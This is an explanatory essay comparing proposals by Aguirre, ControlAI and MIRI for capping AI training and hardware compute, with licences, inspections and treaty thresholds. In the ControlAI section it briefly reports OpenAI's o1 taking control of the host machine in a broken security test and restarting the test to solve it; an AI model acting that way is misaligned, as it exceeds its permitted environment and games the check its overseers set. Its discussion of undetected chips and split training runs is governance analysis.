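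Aguirre gives no separate reason for 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that speed, o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Earlier versions of the essay argue more fully for the caps. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called the caps in his example N and M, but his reasoning implied specific values. GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train and could already compete with typical people at many intellectual tasks, so he suggested that this amount might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. He estimated that such a model matches human text processing speed when run at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Rough estimates of the human brain's computing power fall in the same range, and 30 years at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s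 comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. This close match doesn't show much, because the brain estimates are so uncertain and a model doesn't learn the way a person does.

Aguirre also argued for stopping at the level of GPT-4, even though nobody knows at what point people would lose control of AI, because the race would be harder to interrupt later. Once a developer has built a system at great expense, he said, there is enormous pressure to use it and a risk that someone will leak or steal it. This is a good argument for stopping early, but it doesn't favour 10²⁵ FLOP over any other figure close to what developers had reached at the time.

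The separate reason for limiting speed was that people can't meaningfully supervise a system that works dramatically faster than they do. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about ten H100s, a model like GPT-4 would have run fairly close to human speed. A later draft replaced the placeholder letters with caps of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for inference. By March 2025 the training cap was ten times higher and the inference cap ten thousand times higher.

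Aguirre doesn't explain the second increase, but reasoning models are probably the reason. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, o3 would have needed one to twelve days per puzzle. The new cap suits that kind of work, but it no longer limits simpler work to a speed people can follow. The original GPT-4 used about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, so a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow about 180,000 tokens a second, about 25,000 times the rate Aguirre associates with human thought.

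The hardware checks began at the inference cap in the earlier essay, but begin at a hundredth of it in the final one. Because the cap rose so much, they still start at a cluster a hundred times larger than in the draft that gave figures. The final essay also adds the liability rules and risk tiers. Aguirre had presented limits on computation as the foundation of his plan, but by 2025 they were a backstop to the other measures.

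### Who may change the caps

Both caps are starting values. The international agency could lower them to make up for better algorithms, a power Aguirre added when he revised the first version in early 2024. It could also raise them if it judged this safe, and he suggests a provable guarantee of safety as the standard of evidence. Nobody would have to prove danger before the agency lowered a cap, which is a sensible asymmetry.

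The procedure is much less clear. Aguirre says in one place that the agency would settle the limits "via discussion with the signatories", and in another that the prohibition would last until countries agree internationally to lift it. He gives no voting rule, so it is uncertain whether one country could block a change. He also doesn't say how much algorithms must improve before the agency acts. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could supply that measure.

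Even if the agency never changed the threshold, more people would need permission over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of a given level of computing performance falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster that costs $5 million today would cost about $840,000 in five years, which many small companies could afford. He accepts that the amount of hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small", and that rules based on capability or risk might eventually have to replace the caps.

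### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including Aguirre's. They list several ways his plan would control known chips, such as kill switches and limits on connections, and note that it would track new ones. His plan and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues are the only two for which they list no way to find hidden chips. Aguirre's plan also has no on-site inspectors.

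The gap matters because a cluster of 1,000 H100s is well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which linked 15.7 million to their owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If 100,000 of those were as fast as H100s, they could form about a hundred clusters at the governor's threshold.

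Aguirre's design partly addresses the problem of hidden chips, since a chip that needs fresh permission every few hours is of little use to someone hiding it. This works for chips made with the controls, but owners of older chips could keep them offline and never install the update. The plan would still need some way to search for hardware bought before the rules began.

Better algorithms are the other difficulty. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on training runs or hardware, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study isn't a response to Aguirre's plan, but his caps are high enough that most such research could probably continue as before. Unlike MIRI's agreement, his plan has no general restriction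 on research, so the agency would have to keep lowering the caps.

Aguirre also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would channel all frontier AI development through a single international body and rely more on outright bans. He proposed his own plan because he expects *A Narrow Path* to require even more political will and coordination.

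## ControlAI: a licence for data centres above about 100 H100s

ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded and directs, wants anyone who runs a data centre faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, to hold a licence. This threshold is a tenth of the size at which Aguirre's plan requires permission. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft gave no chip number.

The licence is part of *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a three-phase plan to avoid human extinction from AI. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create regulators that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that rivalry between countries doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2, scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence well enough to build powerful AI that people can control.

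The 20-year figure is partly a planning device. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls it a "forcing function" because it makes people check whether a set of measures would hold for that long, when they might otherwise settle for measures that seem helpful. Miotti also thinks governments need most of that time to build new institutions, but that superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years if nobody intervenes.

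Phase 1 includes an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a joint laboratory called GUARD. GUARD would do research that private companies are forbidden to do, and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. Like MAGIC in Miotti's earlier plan, GUARD would be exempt from limits that apply to everyone else, so MAGIC's critics would presumably object to it too.

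### A cap on each data centre

Miotti argues that computing hardware is to AI roughly what uranium is to nuclear weapons, a physical input that governments can track. He would therefore limit the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. These limits would give governments a breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a country would need to make a bomb after deciding to break its commitments.

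Suppose the cap were 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and an illegal model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A data centre at the cap, running at 40% utilisation, would need about eight years to train it. If the owner secretly doubled the number of chips, training would still take about four years, which would give inspectors time to notice.

In the interview, Miotti calls the limit "pretty high" but doesn't give a figure, and neither does the plan's published summary. The breakout time depends on that limit. With a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a single data centre would finish the same run in a month.

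The podcast's host asked about a developer who hides a large training run by spreading it over a hundred data centres. Miotti replied that this is inefficient, because information travels slowly between sites, and that countries would have to monitor each other and punish violations. The DeepMind research on low-bandwidth training suggests that the inefficiency may not last, in which case enforcement would depend mostly on monitoring.

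### The three licences

ControlAI has put its figures to governments in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for lawmakers, and in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Both documents propose a national regulator that would be built out of the existing government institutes that test AI models and could issue three kinds of licence.

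A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In its application, the developer would have to explain how it plans to manage the risks and how it would shut down a system whose risks turned out to be unacceptable. The European Union uses the same threshold but doesn't require developers to get permission to train above it.

The compute licence covers "cloud service providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s". ControlAI says the licence is meant to keep large-scale computing power from being misused for unregulated AI development. It doesn't explain why it chose 10^17 rather than, say, 10^18.

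The two thresholds fit together well. At 40% utilisation, a data centre at the hardware threshold would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need to combine about 29 such data centres. Unlike the US Commerce Department under the 2023 order, ControlAI's regulator would already have a record of almost any site where someone could secretly train a large model.

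Because of this margin, many owners, such as a university with 150 H100s, would need a licence even though they couldn't train such a model in a reasonable time. The threshold also isn't limited to AI chips, so a sufficiently fast weather supercomputer would need a licence too.

ControlAI doesn't specify a number format or say which machines to count together. The threshold is about 100 H100s if performance is measured in 16-bit, but about 50 if it is measured in 8-bit. A cloud company with 60 H100s in each of two cities would be above the 100-chip threshold if the regulator counts the whole company, but below it if the regulator counts each data centre separately. A regulator could settle both points in its detailed rules, but with a threshold this low, they determine whether quite ordinary businesses need a licence.

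An application licence would be for developers who build products on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for and which sector it serves, and approval would be automatic if the product didn't make the model significantly more capable. ControlAI says this would stop a company from building a dangerous general model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use.

The application licence also partly covers improvements that take little computation. A developer who gave a licensed model the kind of extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would need new approval, however little computation that took. But the rule applies only to licensed models, so someone who added a little training to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could stay outside the system.

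### What a compute licensee must do

Holders of a compute licence would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks. ControlAI doesn't specify what the tracking would involve, but the regulator would at least need to know how many chips a licensee has, where they are, and when it sells or moves them.

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing power. They expected this to help the government see who is developing the most capable models, and to close gaps in export controls. *A Narrow Path* draws on their proposal.

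A startup that wanted to rent 3,000 H100s for three months would first have to prove its identity to the cloud company. The regulator could then ask whether the startup held a training licence, because that many chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. If the startup rented 300 chips from each of ten companies, none of them would see anything unusual, so the regulator would have to compare their records to notice the total. ControlAI doesn't say whether the regulator would do this.

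Below the threshold nobody has these duties, and an unlicensed site just above it would be far too small for satellites to find.

ControlAI treats 10¹⁷ and 10²⁵ as starting values. A new AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would define the thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence, and could order the shutdown of a model or application. This fills the gap that the treaty drafts left for chips, but ControlAI sets no schedule for reviews and no minimum for the thresholds. If the Board lowered the threshold to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, owners of about ten H100s would need a licence, and the brief wouldn't require the Board to consult the legislature.

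Both the brief and the plan propose licensing by computing power and national regulators with strong powers. Neither treats computing power as a sufficient test on its own, and the brief also mentions "general intelligence benchmarks". They differ most clearly on large data centres. The brief sets no maximum size, so a company with 500,000 H100s could operate legally as long as it kept its licence, whereas the cap Miotti described would forbid a data centre above a certain size even if its owner followed every other rule. The brief also concentrates on one country at a time, with ControlAI recommending that the United States act at home first and then lead negotiations on an international deal.

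### Bans at any size

ControlAI would also ban four kinds of AI, however little computation they use. Under the ControlAI brief, the regulator could revoke the licences of a developer that breaks a ban, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

Miotti ignores size because he thinks some capabilities would defeat every other limit. If an AI can improve itself, a developer can train it legally and let it grow past the cap. If it can leave the computers it runs on, it won't stay in the licensed data centre.

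One of the bans is on superintelligence, which the brief describes as AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. This ban is the purpose of the whole plan, but it is hard to apply because, as Miotti says, nobody can measure intelligence and computing power is only a proxy for it. As a stopgap, he suggests giving AI systems the same tasks as people who work remotely. A model that did better than the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, even if it took very little compute to train. The test would catch a sudden improvement in algorithms, but only after someone had built the model.

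Another ban covers "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose developers can't make a convincing safety case for any dangerous abilities they might have. Miotti compares making a safety case to calculating the load a bridge can bear before anyone drives across it. AlphaFold or a program trained only to find cancer in scans would pass easily. A general model could also pass, for example if its developer showed that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model therefore couldn't help anyone make a chemical weapon.

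This ban is the main way the proposal would restrict AI to tools. ControlAI told the US government that "tool" or "narrow" AI could support cancer research, economic growth and national security without the dangers of general systems. A strict regulator could use the ban to stop almost every leading general model because, as Miotti complains, developers are still discovering what their models can do a year after finishing them. A lenient regulator might accept a few weeks of testing as a safety case. The brief doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, which probably matters more to developers than whether the hardware threshold is 100 chips or 1,000.

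The breakout ban forbids AI from escaping its set environment. It also forbids access to outside systems, even with permission, if the regulator considers the access unsafe. Miotti's example is a security test that OpenAI gave to o1. The test was broken, so o1 gained control of the machine that hosted it, started a new copy of the test and solved that instead. It never left OpenAI's servers, and people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. ControlAI's general brief bans systems that are able to escape, while its UK brief bans only the escape itself. Under the UK wording, a model that could escape but hadn't yet done so might be legal.

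The remaining ban, on AI that improves other AI, has drawn the most criticism. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought it added little protection beyond the other bans. The commenter also expected a strong version to be too unpopular to pass and a weak one to be useless. The plan's authors replied that they had limited the ban to "found systems", meaning AI that developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand, so ordinary software would be unaffected. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, as are nearly all useful AI systems today.

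Both sides are partly right, because the definition specifies which systems the ban covers but not how much they may help with AI development. Miotti would forbid GPT-4 from considerably helping to develop GPT-5, but would let an AI transcribe a meeting of AI developers, and he says the ban doesn't cover the use of AI to design chips. An engineer who uses a language model to write code for its successor falls between those cases. AI companies were already doing this when Miotti gave the interview, and he would leave the borderline cases to the courts. That seems optimistic for such a common practice, since companies would have to guess for years what the courts would allow.

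IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) proposes a narrower plan. Policymakers would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into applications of existing AI or into safety work. Companies would find this easier to accept, but dangerous research could continue until someone noticed that it had crossed a threshold. ControlAI proposes its licence largely because it doesn't trust anyone to notice in time.

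### Why ControlAI opposes a ban on data centres

By 2026, some campaigners in the United States were calling for a ban on building data centres. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, opposes such a ban.

ControlAI argues that a US ban on new data centres wouldn't prevent superintelligence. Companies would put the money into better algorithms, which could eventually make existing data centres powerful enough to develop it. ControlAI notes that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen more than 500-fold. Companies could also build data centres abroad, and Chinese firms would carry on regardless.

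They also think the ban would weaken the United States. Leahy and Alfour argue that a country gains by banning superintelligence even if no other country does, because superintelligence would threaten whichever country built it. Its precursors, such as chips and today's AI systems, are useful to armies, scientists and businesses, so a country that gives them up alone falls behind. Leahy and Alfour would therefore restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Possible penalties include export controls on countries that build data centres "above a certain level", for which they give no figure.

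This makes the hardware number a tool for monitoring, while the prohibition itself applies to superintelligence. The compute licence is consistent with that, because it covers existing data centres as well as new ones and lets their owners keep their chips. The cap that Miotti described in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the newer position, unless many countries adopt it together. A training licence that one country enforced strictly would also hold back that country's own companies, much as a construction ban would, though Leahy and Alfour don't discuss this.

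ControlAI wants governments to be able to switch data centres off. It worked with the British MP Alex Sobel on a proposal, described in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency.

The argument about algorithms also counts against ControlAI's own thresholds. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithms from improving. According to *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay on earlier licensing proposals, a compute threshold would work for a few years at most. After that, so many people could afford to train a given model that governments couldn't police them all. ControlAI's plan calls for 20 years.

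Miotti answers that the plan never relied on computing power alone. The bans and the test against remote workers would still legally apply to a dangerous model trained on 50 chips, but the regulator would first have to find the model, and ControlAI doesn't explain how it would do so on hardware that needs no licence. The Board could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to license ever smaller owners. The essay warns that policing everyone would take extraordinary government powers. Miotti accepts that surveillance is a real drawback, and argues that this is a reason to act early, because once dangerous AI has spread to everyone, much more intrusive monitoring may be the only way to control it.

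### Independent regulators in China

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. A critic who examined the plan in light of Chinese politics doubts that China could have such a regulator. Officials there face pressure from the central and local governments and from the companies those governments support. A regulator might begin by overlooking a small under-reported training run and end up protecting a laboratory that was close to superintelligence.

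Local governments are a particular worry for the compute licence because they compete to attract data centres and would often have to check them. The critic cites China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, during which local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air quality monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Provincial officials could just as easily leave a few hundred chips off a register.

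The critic suggests copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, but international inspectors also visit the sites. Competence and outside checks would replace independence. ControlAI could accept this without giving up much, because it already wants international inspections and is flexible about independence. Its proposed UK regulator would sit under a government department, and it concedes that the US one could stay inside the Department of Commerce.

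However, outside inspectors would be much more useful at large sites than at small ones. They could visit every Chinese data centre with 10,000 H100s, but for sites with 100 they would probably have to rely on the local records the critic distrusts.

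## MIRI's draft agreement: what happens above 16 H100-equivalents

MIRI's draft agreement sets its hardware threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, lower than the about 100 H100s above which ControlAI would require a licence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Any larger cluster would have to be housed in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors monitor.

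### From eight GPUs to 16

The first proposed threshold was even lower. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They want countries to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI into places where observers from several treaty members can watch it. They consider a low threshold safest and suggest making it illegal to keep more than "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" without international monitoring.

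The threshold triggers monitoring. Someone with nine GPUs, or nine thousand, could keep using them at a monitored site, provided nobody used them to train or run more powerful new models. Even critical reviewers describe the rule this way. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's remedies draconian, but says an international authority would monitor clusters of more than eight GPUs. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* adds that leading training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs.

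Yudkowsky and Soares offer eight only as an example. They repeat this on the book's website, in their answer to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, where they put the price of nine H100s at $270,000 or more. Their answer also makes clear that by "the most advanced GPUs from 2024" they mean H100s. The phrase could have meant B200s, which NVIDIA announced that year, and eight B200s are as fast as about 18 H100s.

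The same website has a full treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which raises the threshold to 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote to *Article II*, the treaty's list of definitions, this is twice the limit that the book treats as clearly safe, but "likely still safe for some time yet". Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, kept the threshold at 16 in the agreement they published in November 2025, partly because a prohibited training run on that many chips would take about two years. They describe all their thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

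### What counts as a covered chip cluster

Both texts call hardware above the threshold a "covered chip cluster". In the website draft, a set of chips qualifies on speed alone, if it is more than 16 times as fast as one H100. The draft multiplies speed by the number of bits and leaves out sparsity, so an owner can't get a different result by choosing another number format.

The November 2025 report at first repeated this definition. A revised version extended it to any set of AI chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of built-in memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The drafters added the memory threshold to make it harder to train illegally across many small sites.

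This change lowers the limit for some chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but the larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number someone could keep outside a declared facility drops from 50 under the speed test to 16 under the memory test. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so its limit drops from 16 to nine.

| Set of chips | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Above the threshold? |
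|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on both measures |
| One eight-chip B200 server | about 18 | 1,440 GB | Yes, on both measures |
| Ten H200s | 10 | 1,410 GB | Yes, on memory |
| 17 A100s with 80 GB each | about 5 | 1,360 GB | Yes, on memory |
| 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips | about 30 | 1,024 GB | Yes, on speed |

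The three H100 servers and the 32 Google chips are the drafters' own examples. The drafters also list NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (a single rack as fast as about 180 H100s), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and "every supercomputer". The B200 server isn't on their list, but it shows how the threshold will affect newer hardware. One standard server of this next generation is over the limit, although two standard H100 servers fall just within it.

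An owner of two H100 servers, with exactly 16 H100s in total, falls under neither the definition nor the exemption for small owners. The definition covers sets of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the exemption mentions only sets of less than 16.

A set of chips counts as one cluster if it meets the test for location, bandwidth or shared work. The location test doesn't specify how close together the chips must be or whether ownership matters. Suppose three companies each rent space for an eight-chip H100 server in the same commercial data centre. On a literal reading, the servers form a cluster of 24 chips even if they have never exchanged any data.

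Chips in different places count together if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second. Ten links of 3 gigabits per second each would be enough. The threshold is a quarter of the connection speed in the 2023 US order, though the drafters say it is still faster than internet connections outside data centres.

The shared-work test applies however slow the connection between the chips is. A company with 12 H100s in each of two cities has a covered cluster if it uses all 24 to train one model over an ordinary internet line, but probably doesn't if the chips in each city train a separate model.

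The draft agreement's wording is flawed. Its definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and "any set" could in theory include 17 H100s that belong to 17 strangers. This can't be the intended meaning, because the draft lets small owners keep their chips where they are, but a real treaty would need clearer wording.

The agreement would also need a better definition of an AI chip. The drafters include GPUs, Google's TPUs, other processors designed mainly for AI, and possibly other hardware that could be adapted for it, but they leave the exact definition to an annex. Their notes say that governments should monitor any chips above the threshold that could be used to train or run AI. A weather supercomputer would therefore have to be in a declared facility, much as it would need a licence under ControlAI's proposal.

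### Registering and moving the chips

Article V of the agreement, which covers these clusters, binds governments, and they would have to pass laws that bind owners. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find all the covered clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of them to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The register lists the chips' locations, types, quantities and interconnections, with serial numbers if available. Governments must update it at least every 90 days.

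Inspectors must have access to the facilities, and the drafters suggest that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights. A country must not spread its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and the agency can tell it to combine sites. Countries should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, although the drafters concede that this may create more problems than it solves.

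Owners may keep their chips. According to the website's notes on *Article V*, a large data centre can stay where it is, remain privately owned, and continue to run existing models under supervision. A small cluster may have to move to a bigger facility, where its owner would use it over the internet. The drafters don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. That's fair for a startup that rents most of its computing power anyway, but the move would be harder on a hospital or a defence contractor that bought its own chips so that its data would never leave the building.

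The full report suggests ways to make the move easier. Governments could buy chips or offer subsidised electricity to owners who bring them in. In the United States, the government could also take chips by eminent domain, which would require it to pay compensation.

A government that plans to transfer AI chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice. In the website draft, the transfer can go ahead as long as inspectors have had a chance to watch. The report instead requires the agency's approval, except in emergencies. The agency would normally approve sales between member countries and refuse sales to countries outside the agreement.

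Broken chips count as working ones until the agency certifies that they have been destroyed under supervision and by an approved method. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could write off a hundred chips as faulty, repair them and start an undeclared cluster.

The rules on transfers and destruction apply to "AI chips" in general, so as written, a student selling one H100 would have to give two weeks' notice and get an agency's consent. In their notes, however, the drafters ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and decide against registering every such chip. A final agreement would have to adopt one approach or the other, because tracking every sale would involve far more people than tracking clusters does.

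### What inspectors would check

At a declared facility, inspectors would check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training. They could rely on cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's account of what the chips have been doing. To test that account, they could rerun some of the work and compare the results. The agency could also limit how fast the chips exchange data, so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones.

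If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner of a declared cluster must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The revised report also allows for mechanisms that would let the countries in charge of the agreement disable chips remotely.

If one country suspects another of hiding a cluster, it can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under the website draft, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country that has broken the rules may have to give up hardware or face sanctions.

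As a last resort, member countries may also seize covered clusters, sabotage them or destroy them by military force, but only if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. A forgotten cluster of 17 H100s at a university would violate Article V but wouldn't meet this condition. An unauthorised training run above the agreement's limits would meet it, because the drafters presume that any such run is an attempt to build superintelligence.

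A country that wants to leave the agreement must give a year's notice. During that year, it must hand over all its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.

### Owners of smaller sets

People with fewer chips may keep them outside declared facilities, as long as they don't combine or connect them to form a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments may not split up existing clusters to get under the threshold. For example, a company that had 24 H100s in one building when the agreement took effect couldn't avoid the rule by sending eight to each of three towns.

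The exemption would probably help existing owners more than new buyers. Article VI requires the agency to track all newly made AI chips until they are installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, this would stop a small lab from buying four new chips and putting them in its own server room. The lab could keep the chips it already had, but as those aged, it would come to depend on declared facilities.

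The drafters accept that private citizens might gather loose chips into a secret cluster. They expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments have registered all the larger sets, and they count on whistleblowers to report any new clusters.

### The limits on training

The agreement also limits how much computation developers may use to train a model, wherever the training happens. A lab with 12 H100s is below the hardware threshold, but at 40% utilisation it would reach 10²² FLOP in about 24 days and would need approval for the run. A company with 10,000 H100s has to declare them even if it only uses them to serve an old chatbot.

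Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run before it starts and give the agency all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Developers may use only methods on an approved list, a rule that supports the agreement's separate restrictions on research. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

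The report is much stricter than the website draft, which has no list of approved methods and grants approval automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. Under the report, a single inspector from either country can block a run by not signing. During a trade dispute, a Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's harmless project, or an American inspector could hold up a Chinese company's.

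Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Scher and colleagues note that this limit is only slightly below the training compute of many near-frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The companies could continue to run both models, but they couldn't train new ones with that much compute.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which means any training after a model's first stage, including further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The drafters think governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop people from changing them substantially.

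This partly addresses improvements like the one from GPT-4o to o1. But 10²³ FLOP is about what 100 H100s can perform in a month, so a developer with the inspectors' approval could still change an existing model quite a lot.

The draft agreement counts operations as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two. This avoids the problem in Miotti's 2023 treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations.

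The agreement doesn't specify how to count several runs on the same model. A developer could train one model in 100 runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each. The total would be 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but no single run would need approval. The agency would probably treat the series as one run, and Aguirre's method, which counts all the computation that contributed to a model, would explicitly rule this out.

The agency may exempt some projects, allowing supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving cars, medical technology, safety tests and other work that its director considers safe. It may also decide to normally approve such projects in the middle range. This is one of the most important clauses in the agreement for anyone who wants AI to develop only as a tool, because the exemption depends on what a system is for. A medical model could therefore be much larger than any new chatbot.

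### Who can change the numbers

The agency's Director-General can immediately change the training limits or the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the report, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

The website draft has the same 30-day rule but a different council, with 15 members including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the members can't agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six votes could change the threshold against the wishes of both the United States and China. Neither government would be likely to sign a treaty on those terms, which makes the report's version more realistic.

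The veto could reverse a necessary cut to the threshold. Suppose better algorithms made 16 H100s dangerous and the Director-General lowered the threshold to eight, a reduction the drafters consider possible. If either government vetoed the change, the threshold would return to 16 a month after the cut. The emergency power still preserves some speed, since the agency can act first and governments can argue afterwards.

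An emergency cut to the threshold would also be hard on chip owners. The draft gives them 120 days from the date the agreement takes effect to move their chips, but it sets no new deadline for owners who end up above a lowered threshold. A lab with 12 H100s could be in violation overnight, pay to move its chips to a declared facility, and then find that the old threshold had been restored. A real agreement would need a grace period, perhaps one that let the lab leave its chips in place if it switched them off and let inspectors check.

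The agency would test models trained under the agreement to see whether the limits still made sense. Neither text sets a minimum for the cluster threshold, so in the report's version the veto is the only firm protection against a very low number.

### Starting with the largest data centres

MIRI expects countries to adopt these measures in stages. In the path it describes, the United States and China first track their own chips and promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they tell each other about major training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits.

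Once an agreement exists, countries could also apply the hardware rule in stages. In the example on the book's website, governments declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Smaller sites follow later, but the drafters don't set dates for them. If the original 120-day deadline still applied, governments would have 80 days left for all sites between 16 and 10,000 H100-equivalents.

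This order matches what inspectors can do. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are, and they would have time to prepare for the smaller ones. The drafters compare this approach to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

The drawback is that a government would know weeks in advance which sites came next and could use the time to move chips from a 12,000-chip data centre into a dozen smaller buildings. The agreement forbids breaking up clusters to avoid the rule, but inspectors could prove a violation only if they knew what had been in the building before.

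## Why MIRI chose 16, and the objections

In notes to Article V, Scher and colleagues explain why they set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. An illegal training run on that many chips would take about two years. Few individuals own that much hardware, and smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They also expect training on this scale to carry little risk, provided governments restrict AI research as well. Of these reasons, only the two-year calculation gives a number near 16, and it depends on a training limit that MIRI chose on other grounds.

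### How long an illegal run would take

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, they take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training is illegal. Scher and colleagues accept that people could use undeclared chips to reach the lower limit, but consider it "somewhat impractical" to reach the higher one.

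In 16-bit, all the times double. They grow by another quarter if utilisation is 40%.

| Format and utilisation | 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for post-training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for any training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit at 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16-bit at 50% | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16-bit at 40% | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years |

A regulator should plan around the 8-bit figures, because the agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation and anyone hurrying to finish before inspectors arrive would use the faster format. Newer chips such as the B200 can also calculate in 4-bit. If developers learn to train well in 4-bit, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a year, although the model might be weaker because 4-bit numbers are less precise.

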